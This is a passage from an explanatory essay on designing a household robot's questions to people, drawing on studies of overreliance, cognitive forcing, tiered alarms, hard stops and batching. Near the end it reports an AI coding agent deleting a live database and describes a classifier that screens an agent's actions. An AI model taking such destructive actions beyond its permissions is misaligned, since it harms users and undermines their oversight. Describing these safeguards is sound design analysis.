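All the changes among high scorers were significant, but among low scorers only the improvement in finding the carbohydrate source was significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

The figures support that conclusion only weakly. High scorers improved by 21 points at finding the carbohydrate source and low scorers by 17, which is nearly the same. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately and reported no direct test of whether their gains differed. A gain that is significant in one group and not in another can still be the same size in both. The high scorers also had more room to improve because they followed the wrong advice more often to begin with, while low scorers more often chose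 some other wrong ingredient.

High scorers on the trait disliked the forcing functions, while low scorers didn't seem to mind them, so Buçinca and colleagues propose stricter versions for people who are less inclined to think hard. In a home, the robot might ask the father for his own answer first and give the cook a plain explanation. But the robot would have to know who was answering, and the father might reasonably object if he found out why he was getting the harder questions.

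### Answering first and then giving way

Asking people for their own answer first doesn't stop the machine from influencing them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then switched to the suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.36, so people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Text explanations were the most persuasive kind for people with no previous AI experience, whether or not the AI was right.

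Suppose a family would spot half of all hazards at the hob without help, but switches away from a third of its correct answers when the robot disagrees. It would then catch only about a third of the hazards. The robot can avoid some of this loss by treating the family's first answer as evidence. If the daughter says "that ring's still hot" before she has heard the plan, the robot should put the board in the rack without asking her to reconsider, because the question could lead her to abandon a correct answer.

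If a user answers before hearing the robot's guess, her answer is more useful to the robot than her agreement would be, because her mistakes are less likely to match the robot's.

### Questioning the robot's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on plans, which are closer than single recommendations to what a robot proposes. In their main experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, the AI produced a list of steps and a draft based on them. The researchers put an error in three of the five plans: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. The errors carried over into the drafts.

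Participants first rated how ready the work was. The 60 people in the control group then clicked "Proceed". Another 45 had to choose a step in the plan and either pick the assumption behind it from a short list or write their own. A what-if group of 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. The other 59 did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

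People who named assumptions accepted the flawed work least often, and those who answered what-if questions accepted it most often. No other two groups differed significantly in overreliance. Naming assumptions did better than doing both exercises or neither, but those differences could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking what-if questions, but little evidence that either works better than a "Proceed" button.

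A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. After adjustment, people who named assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of an accurate review (an odds ratio of 0.45), yet their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The adjusted ranking of the groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one. Accuracy on tasks with errors is also higher in the adjusted model but lower in the raw figures. One possible explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded right answers as wrong in the model. If so, the corrected results would show that naming assumptions worked better than no forcing. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, so a designer shouldn't use the adjusted result as evidence for or against naming assumptions.

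Another complication in the comparison is that a language model wrote the lists of possible assumptions for each step, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. People who named assumptions therefore saw specific suggestions about assumptions the plan might depend on, and those suggestions may have helped as much as the thinking did. One participant whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. The assumptions exercise led this person to notice that the AI was relying on information nobody had given it.

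When the robot asks "Am I assuming that the ring is cold?", it is also giving a hint. Like a question about the facts, this helps only if the robot has thought of the right hazard.

Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how demanding the work felt overall. People rated the combination of the two exercises as the most helpful, although it didn't measurably reduce overreliance. A manufacturer that asks families which kind of question they find most useful could therefore choose the wrong one.

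### When more thinking doesn't help

Forcing functions don't always reduce overreliance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, published in 2026, in which an AI advised 373 people on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition.

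One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only when people have the information they need to answer. In the meal experiment, participants could see the rice in the photograph. A case description doesn't show whether a patient will become violent, so a person who stops to think may find nothing that contradicts the AI. Someone on the sofa who is asked about a hot stove ring has the same problem. He can think for 30 seconds and still know no more, unless he remembers that somebody made soup.

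Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from forcing in their own experiment with manipulative chatbots either. When people had to write a response to the timely warning, they followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, which was not significantly different from the 71.7% without a warning or the 53.7% with the warning alone. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm from the extra step. But the result doesn't support requiring a family to write a long response to a robot's question about the hob. *Who Does What?* mentions other research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

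Partial explanations have a similar limit. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments in which people received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, they did so only compared with no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better.

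That makes sense for a problem like the shortest path, where a full solution is probably easier to check than half of one. For the hob, leaving out the conclusion "the board could melt" shortens the message and might make an adult think. But the robot can safely leave out a conclusion only if the listener can infer it, and a child or a guest who doesn't know that glass hobs stay hot may hear only a remark about a pan.

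### Pausing only when trust is high

A forcing function on every question is tiring, so designers have looked for ways to use it selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) bases that choice on people's trust in the AI. Participants answered 30 questions in a row. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

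Trust strongly affected whether participants switched to the AI's answer. In a version of the study with medical doctors, those who had first given a different answer accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis in 26% of cases when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Answering first therefore did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

The experiment with pauses used school science questions and had 30 people in each group. In one group, whenever someone's trust was above 8, the program showed the AI's advice, asked the person to consider it carefully and blocked the final answer for 10 seconds. This reduced overreliance. In another group, whenever someone's trust was below 5, the program showed an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice. This was meant to stop people from dismissing good advice, but it had little effect. Only the delay at high trust came after the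 advice and asked people to think about it.

Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test a pause on every question, so the experiment doesn't establish that selective pauses work better than constant ones. They did compare selective and constant use of counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these only when people's trust was high reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one version of the task it led to worse decisions at high trust than showing none.

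This method would be difficult to use at home because the robot has to know how much the person trusts it. The participants reported their trust after every question, and a family wouldn't put up with that for long. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of each person's answers and the AI's successes. Their best estimate had a correlation of only about 0.5 with reported trust, and none of the methods was good at identifying moments of high trust.

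The trigger is also poorly suited to a highly reliable robot. The AI in these experiments was right about 70% of the time, so people's trust rose and fell. If a robot's proposals were safe 199 times out of 200, nearly everyone's trust would soon be above 8, and the robot would pause at almost every question.

The robot's own suspicion is a better trigger. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. In their experiment, forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed by 16 percentage points. If it did the same for the hob, where a melted board takes 1,800 seconds to scrape off, and p is the chance that the ring is hot, a wait would save more time than it takes when

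p × 0.16 × 1,800 > length of the wait in seconds.

A 30-second wait is worthwhile if the chance that the ring is hot is more than about one in ten, and a 10-second wait if it is more than about one in 29. Ordinarily the chance is one in 200, so forcing saves less than a second and a half per question and neither wait is justified. After the robot has seen a pan on the ring, the chance is one in five, so forcing saves about 58 seconds and both waits are justified. These break-even points assume that the effect carries over from meals to hobs and that needless refusals have no downside, so the true break-even points are probably higher.

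### Forcing thought from across the room

In the meal, plan and trust experiments, people sat at a screen with the problem in front of them and had no other task. A household robot will often be talking to someone chopping onions in the next room. Some of the six types work less well in that situation than others.

Having the person answer before the robot makes a suggestion suits speech best. "Where should this plastic board go?" takes about three seconds to say and can't be answered with yes or no. If the cook says "in the rack", the robot can do that without mentioning the hob. If she says "on the hob", it can tell her that a pan was on the left ring ten minutes ago and ask her to check the heat. A content question about the ring has the same advantage, provided the robot asks it before offering its own guess.

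An enforced wait is the hardest forcing function to transfer from a screen to a robot. On a screen, the delay keeps people in front of the problem, though they may look away. The cook across the room from a robot will go back to her onions as soon as it stops talking, and after 30 seconds she may have forgotten what it asked. The robot can make better use of a pause by standing still with the board until somebody walks over, tests the ring and gives it an answer.

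Revealing the plan on request is easy to do by voice, but a busy person may never ask. That is harmless if the robot waits for an answer before acting, but dangerous if it treats a lack of interest as consent.

Naming assumptions can work in speech if the list is short. "I'm assuming the ring is cold, the board is dry and nobody needs the hob. Which of those should I check?" takes about eight seconds to say. "The ring" is a useful answer even from someone who can't leave the sofa, because the robot can then keep the board away from the hob until somebody has tested the glass. But people could easily start saying "None of them" as reflexively as they would say yes. The what-if question is the least promising, because of how it performed in the plan experiment and because "it would melt" doesn't help the robot decide.

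A partial explanation is the quickest to hear, but the robot should follow it with a question that requires an observation. For example, "There was a pan on that ring ten minutes ago. Does the glass feel warm?" gives the listener a way to act on the clue. She could still say "no" from the next room without touching the glass. If the robot sees that nobody has gone near the hob, it should ask again or use the rack.

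The laboratory sessions were too short to show how a family would learn to answer such questions. People in the meal experiment used each forcing function for 13 questions, including one for practice, and those reviewing plans saw theirs five times. By the fiftieth evening, the cook may say "in the rack" before the robot has finished asking, whatever it is holding. That habit would keep plastic off the hob but also put wet oven gloves among the clean plates. In the meal, plan and trust experiments, the machine was also wrong at least a quarter of the time, far more often than a household robot should be.

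## Matching the form of the question to its urgency

When a robot asks about cups, towels and hot stove rings in the same voice, a cook can't tell which question deserves more thought. She learns that most of its questions are alike and starts answering "in the rack" before it has finished speaking. The robot could instead sort its queries into urgency tiers. Queries in the same tier would share a way of interrupting, a time limit and a default action if nobody answers.

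### Four quantities behind the word "risk"

Risk, the obvious basis for sorting queries, covers four quantities. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is the chance that it happens. Reversibility is how easily the household could undo it. Time left to act is how long the robot can wait for an answer before the delay causes harm or removes the choice.

| Situation | Severity | Likelihood | Reversibility | Time left to act |
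|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water drips slowly under the sink | High, since the floor could rot | High | Poor once the wood has rotted | Days |
| Ice cream is melting on the counter, though someone may be about to serve it | Trivial | Near certain | None | Minutes |
| A letter on the floor looks like rubbish | High if it is the only copy | Low | Complete until the bin lorry comes | Until collection day |
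| The robot wants to put the plastic board where a pan stood ten minutes ago | Moderate | One in five | Half an hour of scraping | As long as the robot can hold the board |
| Oil in a pan has begun to smoke | Very high | High | None after a fire | Under a minute |

A robot that ranked these by severity would call somebody out of the bath about the drip and leave the ice cream until after dinner. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives the expected loss, but not when the robot needs the answer. Reversibility can also change with time. If the robot wrongly bins the letter on Monday, people can retrieve it only until Thursday's collection.

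Hospitals use software to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, but they have struggled to grade even severity. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how to name or divide the levels. One expert on its panel argued that a combination should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative. An easy alternative is a good reason to accept less risk, but it doesn't make the harm any worse. Rather than let the alternative raise the severity grade, a robot can use it as the default when nobody replies. If a drying rack stands beside the hob, it puts the board there.

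### Four tiers, and what silence means in each

| Tier and example | Signal | Form of question | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act and log:** which shelf a cup goes on | None, only a log entry | None | None | The robot has already acted, and the family can reverse it |
| **Hold for later:** whether to bin the letter | A silent mark on a screen | A choice or a question about a fact, with a photo | Until the matter falls due, such as the night before collection | The letter stays in the house |
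| **Pause and ask:** the board and the left ring | The robot's ordinary voice | The plan, the evidence and a question about a fact | Two minutes, with one reminder | The board goes in the rack |
| **Stop and alert:** smoking oil | A loud sound that the robot uses for nothing else, and a message to every phone | The danger and an instruction, then a question if the robot needs one | Seconds | The robot has already switched off the ring and keeps clear of the pan |

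The time limits are guesses that a manufacturer would have to test.

To choose a tier, the robot first checks whether harm is under way or would start before anyone could answer an ordinary question. If so, it stops and raises an alert. Otherwise, it acts and logs what it did if the household could easily undo the action, or if the expected loss is smaller than the effort of answering. Of the remaining queries, it holds those that can wait and asks the rest at once.

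By this rule, the robot doesn't need to ask about the ice cream, despite the short deadline. It puts the ice cream in the freezer, and anyone who wanted it can take it out again. The board is a borderline case, because the robot needs an immediate answer only if somebody wants the counter. Otherwise, it could leave the board there and ask after dinner.

Above the lowest tier, the robot never treats silence as permission. A reflexive approver still has to say yes, so a robot that went ahead after two minutes without an answer would protect the household even less than one that relied on reflexive approval.

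The tier also limits how much thinking the robot can ask of people. While the robot is standing still with the board, it can reasonably ask the cook where she would put the board before giving its own plan. When oil is smoking, people need an instruction they can follow immediately, so the robot should say, "The oil is smoking. I've switched the ring off. Don't pour water on it."

### Why the loudest signal has to be rare

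*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach common in safety-related workplaces. Designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false. People then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all.

Tiers can help because people pay attention to a signal that is usually right. Suppose a robot asks 20 questions a day, or 7,300 a year, and plays the same chime before each. Of the year's questions, 44 concern something unsafe. Now suppose the robot sorts the same questions into tiers.

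| Signal | Queries a year | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chime for everything | 7,300 | 44 | 0.6% |
| Stop and alert | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Pause and ask | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Hold for later, or act and log | 7,140 | 6 | 0.08% |

Removing the minor queries raises the share of top-tier alerts that are real from 0.6% to 80% and cuts spoken interruptions from 20 a day to about three a week. Getting up to check the hob is worth the effort when the chance of harm is 20%, but not when it is 0.6%. However, six unsafe actions now get little or no attention, and the benefit depends on the robot sorting the other 38 correctly.

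### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each with a different chance of being right. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four participants, who carried out a tracking task while watching four numbers for signs of a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The graded display could help participants divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to the load.

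In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk ran a larger test with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtraction problems while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. When the system flagged a container, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair it and couldn't inspect it themselves. The three systems tested each flagged 68 containers but differed in how finely they graded them.

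| System | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students acted on every red alert once red alerts were usually correct. They made fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. But almost all the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not fall significantly.

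The table shows why. With one level, students ignored 30 alerts, about 13 of which (43%) would have been right. With two levels, they ignored 40 yellow alerts, about 12 of which (29%) would have been right. By the same arithmetic, unnecessary repairs fell from about 22 to 10. Grading the alerts shifted the neglect to the yellow ones, which were less harmful to ignore but much more numerous.

In a household, tiers can reduce needless refusals without increasing the share of real problems caught, unless people also check the less certain alerts. Unlike the students, someone in a family can check by holding a hand above the ring. But Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students using three levels may have treated yellow like the green "all clear", reducing the system to two categories. A family could likewise come to treat "hold for later" as "never".

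People may ignore even an accurate signal. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier studies, in which people performed better with more reliable warnings. Guidance for industrial control rooms nevertheless follows the same principle as the robot's tiers, reserving the highest priority for a small minority of alarms.

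### Drug alerts with and without tiers

The best-known field evidence comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). The study compared two academic medical centres whose ordering systems used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. The two sites produced 71,350 alerts over a year.

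| Alerts that clinicians complied with | With tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate reflects what the software allowed, so it doesn't show whether doctors were thinking harder. At the tiered site, the most severe alerts were hard stops, warnings that nobody can dismiss until a stated condition is met. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same comparison, labels the figure as a hard stop.

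The moderately severe alerts are more informative, because a 29% compliance rate shows that doctors could still override them. The slide suggests that doctors complied more often because they saw fewer interruptive alerts and were less tired of them. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors weren't randomly assigned to them. Compliance also doesn't measure how many errors the alerts caught, since a doctor who cancels a good order because an alert appeared is counted as a success.

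Removing minor alerts has had a smaller effect in practice than the robot example might suggest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that after a Baltimore hospital began showing only severe warnings about drug combinations, acceptance of those warnings rose from 2.1% to 3.9% among orders that triggered a single alert.

Even that rise may not mean that clinicians paid more attention. They accepted 398 of 19,217 warnings before the change and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. Suppose the hospital had also shown about 4,461 severe warnings in the earlier period, and clinicians had accepted 3.9% of them. They would then have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate ones. Removing the intermediate warnings would raise the overall acceptance rate to 3.9% without changing how anyone responded to a severe warning. According to the study, the two levels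 couldn't be separated in the earlier data.

Warnings about allergies and duplicate orders are a better test of whether reducing the number of alerts restores attention, since the hospital hadn't changed those warnings. Acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicates and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies. But the hospital had changed only the number of alerts, and different kinds of warning still appeared in the same box, font and colour. The tiered site in Paterno's comparison presented alerts differently according to their severity, which may matter as much as reducing their number.

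A top-tier label doesn't help if the software applies it to alerts that don't warrant it. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced almost half of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, so the main problem was the labelling. People would likewise dismiss a robot's most urgent queries if it used them for minor matters.

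### A hard stop that delayed treatment

If people override even severe warnings, a designer may want to take the choice away. A trial in Philadelphia shows that this can work well but can also go wrong. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an alert that blocked doctors and nurse practitioners from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. To get past it, they had to phone the pharmacist or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this near-hard stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

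With the block, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with 13.5% under existing practice. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure of the alert that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical. It later ended the trial early because four patients whose clinicians had the block had treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Still, orders for only 52 patients had triggered the block, so about one in 13 were affected. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't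 clear whether the benefit of preventing the drug combinations outweighed this harm.

HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* reports that Strom advises using hard alerts extremely sparingly. His example of a suitable case is a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

Later reviews are more favourable to hard stops, with reservations. Bresnick, in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. Four studies compared hard stops with warnings that people could dismiss after giving a reason, and three favoured the hard stops. None compared how often patients came to harm. Some clinicians avoided a form that contained a hard stop. Researchers in another study suspected that people were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block.

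Families could get around a hard stop just as easily. If the robot refuses to use the hob until someone reports that the ring is cold, a person in a hurry can say "cold" without checking.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, another systematic review, still cites the Philadelphia delays as a reason for caution. It also notes that only interruptive alerts have support from randomised trials. Studies of passive alerts reported good results but were not randomised, so there is less evidence that people will act on the silent mark a robot uses for held queries.

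### A robot holding a pot of soup

A robot holding a plastic board can stop and wait almost indefinitely. But it might instead have lifted a pot of boiling soup off the burner before seeing a tea towel on the trivet where it meant to put the pot. If it freezes and asks where the soup should go while everyone is upstairs, the pot hangs at the height of a child's head, and each minute adds to the chance that someone walks into it.

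Suppose the chance of a spill is one in 1,000 for each minute of waiting, or about 1% over ten minutes. If returning the pot to the ring carries a chance of one in 5,000, waiting the ten minutes is about 50 times as dangerous. The Philadelphia alert had the same weakness. It was designed as if blocking the drug were the safe choice, although some patients urgently needed it.

A robot can avoid most of this trouble by checking the trivet and asking about it before it lifts the pot. If it has already lifted the pot, a hard stop should rule out one destination, such as the towel, and leave the others open. A rule against moving until someone answers would be dangerous. The robot should default to an arrangement that can safely be left for hours, such as the pot back on the ring with the heat off. Somebody who comes downstairs should be able to overrule the stop with a few words, since they may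 see a safe spot that the robot has missed.

### How tiers go wrong

Alerts tend to accumulate in the most interruptive tier. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who received, designed or governed alerts at a Boston hospital. The clinicians wanted alerts to interrupt them in proportion to the danger. Staff involved in governing alerts described a preference for over-alerting, because safety leaders feared that someone would otherwise miss a problem. New alerts often followed an accident or a new regulation.

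Alerts were hard to remove. The committee that had requested an alert usually had to agree to retire it, and the hospital retired between zero and two a month out of thousands. About 430 invitees did not reply, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented, but the incentives the participants describe would exist elsewhere too.

A robot manufacturer has similar incentives. It would get the blame for a fire its robot failed to announce, while the family would put up with the false alarms. One remedy is to limit how many kinds of event may use the loudest signal, so that adding one means demoting another. The number of alerts can't be limited, because a robot must report a fire however many alerts it has already given. The Boston hospital also runs new alerts silently for a few weeks and counts how often they would have gone off. A manufacturer could test new warnings the same way before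 making them audible.

Strict limits create the opposite problem, because the robot may put a real hazard in a low tier and nobody hears about it. AMIA's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) advises hospitals to limit warnings about drug combinations to severe risks. After the Baltimore hospital did so, the number of single warnings that clinicians accepted fell by 223 over five months. Some of the orders that clinicians had previously erased in response to these warnings may have been real mistakes.

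Checking a sample of the low-tier decisions would rarely reveal such errors in a single home. In the example with 7,300 queries, a family that checked one in 50 of the low-tier decisions would review 143 a year and find one of the six hazards about once in eight years. A manufacturer that pooled samples from 10,000 homes would find about 1,200 hazards a year, but the families would have to agree to share records of what happens in their kitchens.

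The hardest failure to prevent occurs when the system that made the mistake also sets the tier. A robot that doesn't know glass stays hot will rate the board as harmless, assign it to "act and log" and melt it without asking, so better wording of its questions can't help. A fixed rule such as "anything that melts, on any ring, requires at least a question" can help because it doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of the danger. The robot still has to recognise that the board is plastic, and the family will hear more questions about cold rings.

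### Tiers in current software agents

Software agents already use parts of this scheme. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions while the agent worked, and the researchers found none that adapted its screening to the risk of the action. Many let users click "always allow", which expands the agent's permissions and never narrows them again. The paper attributes the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work. A home robot with an "always allow" option could stop asking about crystal after a family tells it to stop asking about cups.

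Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. According to Anthropic, actions such as reading or searching files go ahead without review because they can't change anything. Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them through version control. A classifier reviews everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Turning on auto mode also disables any "always allow" rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code.

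These tiers depend largely on reversibility, which suits software. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier should block it, because the request was vague and the deletion is permanent. Treating reading as harmless is more debatable, because reading a password can't be undone. However, the agent could send the password to an outside website only if the classifier allowed it.

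Anthropic also partly separates the system that sets the tier from the one that may have made the mistake. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them, so those reasons can't sway its decision. A household robot could do the same by giving a separate program the camera image and the planned movement, but not the robot's conclusion that the ring is cold. If the robot and the separate program relied on the same camera, though, neither would detect the heat.

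When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, much as the robot might turn to the drying rack. It stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If it has no screen on which to ask, it shuts down. A robot that followed this rule would have to put down anything it was carrying, such as the soup, before shutting down.

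## Grouping low-stakes questions

By the end of dinner, a robot may have a dozen questions that could wait and whose wrong answers the family could easily undo. It can reduce interruptions in three ways. All three are called batching, but they leave people with very different decisions to make.

This evening the robot is tidying the living room. A letter is on the floor, a wool jumper hangs over a chair, a jigsaw covers the table, a step stool is in the middle of the carpet, and the air is stuffy.

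| Arrangement | What the robot says | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, delivered together | "I have five questions. Is the letter rubbish? Whose is the jumper? Who is still using the jigsaw? Where does the stool go? Which window should I open?" | Each item |
| One approval for a whole plan | "I'll bin the letter, wash the jumper, box up the jigsaw, put the stool under the window and open the window. Shall I go ahead?" | Whether the plan as a whole is acceptable |
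| Standing permission | "From now on, may I bin any paper I find on the floor?" | A rule, before seeing the cases it will cover |

When a robot asks about each item separately, the listener has to answer every question, and "yes" doesn't answer one like "Whose is the jumper?" When the robot asks about the whole plan, a single "yes" also approves the step about the stool, even if the listener stopped paying attention at the jumper. But a plan shows how the steps fit together. A stool under a window and an open window are each harmless alone, but together they let a toddler climb up to the opening.

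A standing permission leaves the person with the least to judge. If a birth certificate later slides off the desk, the robot decides, without asking, whether the permission covers it.

### What grouping saves

A question takes more of a person's time than the answer alone, because they also have to stop what they are doing and later find their place again. If stopping and resuming takes *I* seconds and each answer takes *a* seconds, *k* questions take *k* × (*I* + *a*) seconds when the robot asks them separately and *I* + *k* × *a* seconds when it asks them together. With 20 seconds for the interruption and five for each answer, six questions take 150 seconds separately and 50 together.

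Some robots work on the opposite assumption. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes one that gives asking the highest penalty immediately after its last question, then steadily lowers the penalty to a minimum. The second question in a batch would therefore carry the highest penalty. Both assumptions can be right. A cook who has just gone back to her onions will resent another interruption, but if she is still looking at the screen, she can answer a second question in a few seconds. After getting an answer, the robot should either ask its next question at once or leave her alone for a good while.

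Holding questions also lets the robot choose when to ask them. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Those interrupted mid-task took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious. The errors were in their own work, so the experiment doesn't show whether people also answer questions better at a break.

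### Waiting for a break, up to a limit

With bounded deferral, if someone is busy when a message arrives, the system holds it until they are free or a preset time limit passes. Without the limit, a robot that always waited for a break might never get to ask.

*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani) studied how long such waits would be for 113 office workers at Microsoft. The workers set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. Over three days, software recorded 4,803 busy spells. They lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

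The average message would wait slightly longer than 43 seconds, because a message that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one. The expected wait is

(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) ÷ 86 ≈ 53 seconds.

Using a week of email logs from two employees, Horvitz and colleagues calculated that a limit as short as four minutes would have cut the alerts arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other. Neither employee used the system that week, so these figures are forecasts of fewer interruptions and don't show whether the employees would have felt calmer.

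Busy spells at home can be much longer, since bathing a child might take half an hour. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat the length of the wait as a decision problem, and a simple version works for a robot. Let h be the chance that the person becomes free in the next minute, s the time saved by asking at a break, and d the loss from another minute's delay. Waiting another minute is worthwhile while

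h × s > d.

Suppose asking at a break saves 30 seconds, and the household loses five seconds of useful work for each minute the robot stands holding a jumper. If the person has a one in three chance of becoming free in the next minute, waiting that minute saves ten seconds on average, so the robot should wait. If they have just started a film and the chance is one in 50, waiting saves only 0.6 seconds on average, so the robot should put the jumper back on the chair and do something else. The question about the letter can wait for days.

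When time runs out, an email system has to deliver the message, but a household robot often has the better option of leaving an object where it is.

### Robots that can tell when someone is busy

The robot has to recognise a break before it can use it. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) built a robot for *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* that estimated whether a person could be interrupted from their gaze, posture and nearby objects. They tested it on 42 people who assembled wooden structures in a mock factory and took breaks on a couch. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with a structure of its own. It approached after a random wait, when its software estimated that the person could be interrupted, or when a hidden person gave the signal.

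| What decided the moment | Requests that came mid-task | Median time until people began helping, for mid-task requests | Median rating of timing and consideration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 41% | 48 seconds | 4 |
| The robot's software | 32% | 21 seconds | 7 |
| A hidden person | 4% | 12 seconds | 9 |

People clearly preferred the better-timed requests, though they completed about as many tasks in every group. The software did modestly better than chance, and the difference in how soon people began helping could be due to chance. Two people with the same instructions took turns as the hidden operator. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes sent the robot in just as someone was finishing, so even human judges disagree about what counts as a good moment.

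Banerjee and colleagues defined a good moment as one when the person had nothing else to do. At home, that person may also be the one who knows least. If the robot has a question about a jumper, the father on the sofa is free to answer, but the daughter doing her homework owns the jumper and knows that it shrinks. A robot that always asks whoever looks idle will get quick answers from the wrong person. If the question can wait, the robot should hold it until the daughter finishes her homework.

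### Phone notifications three times a day

The best field evidence on batching comes from a study of phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned smartphone owners in India to receive notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or not at all. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages. The experiment lasted two weeks, following a week of normal use. The analysis covers the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys.

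| Average rating | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
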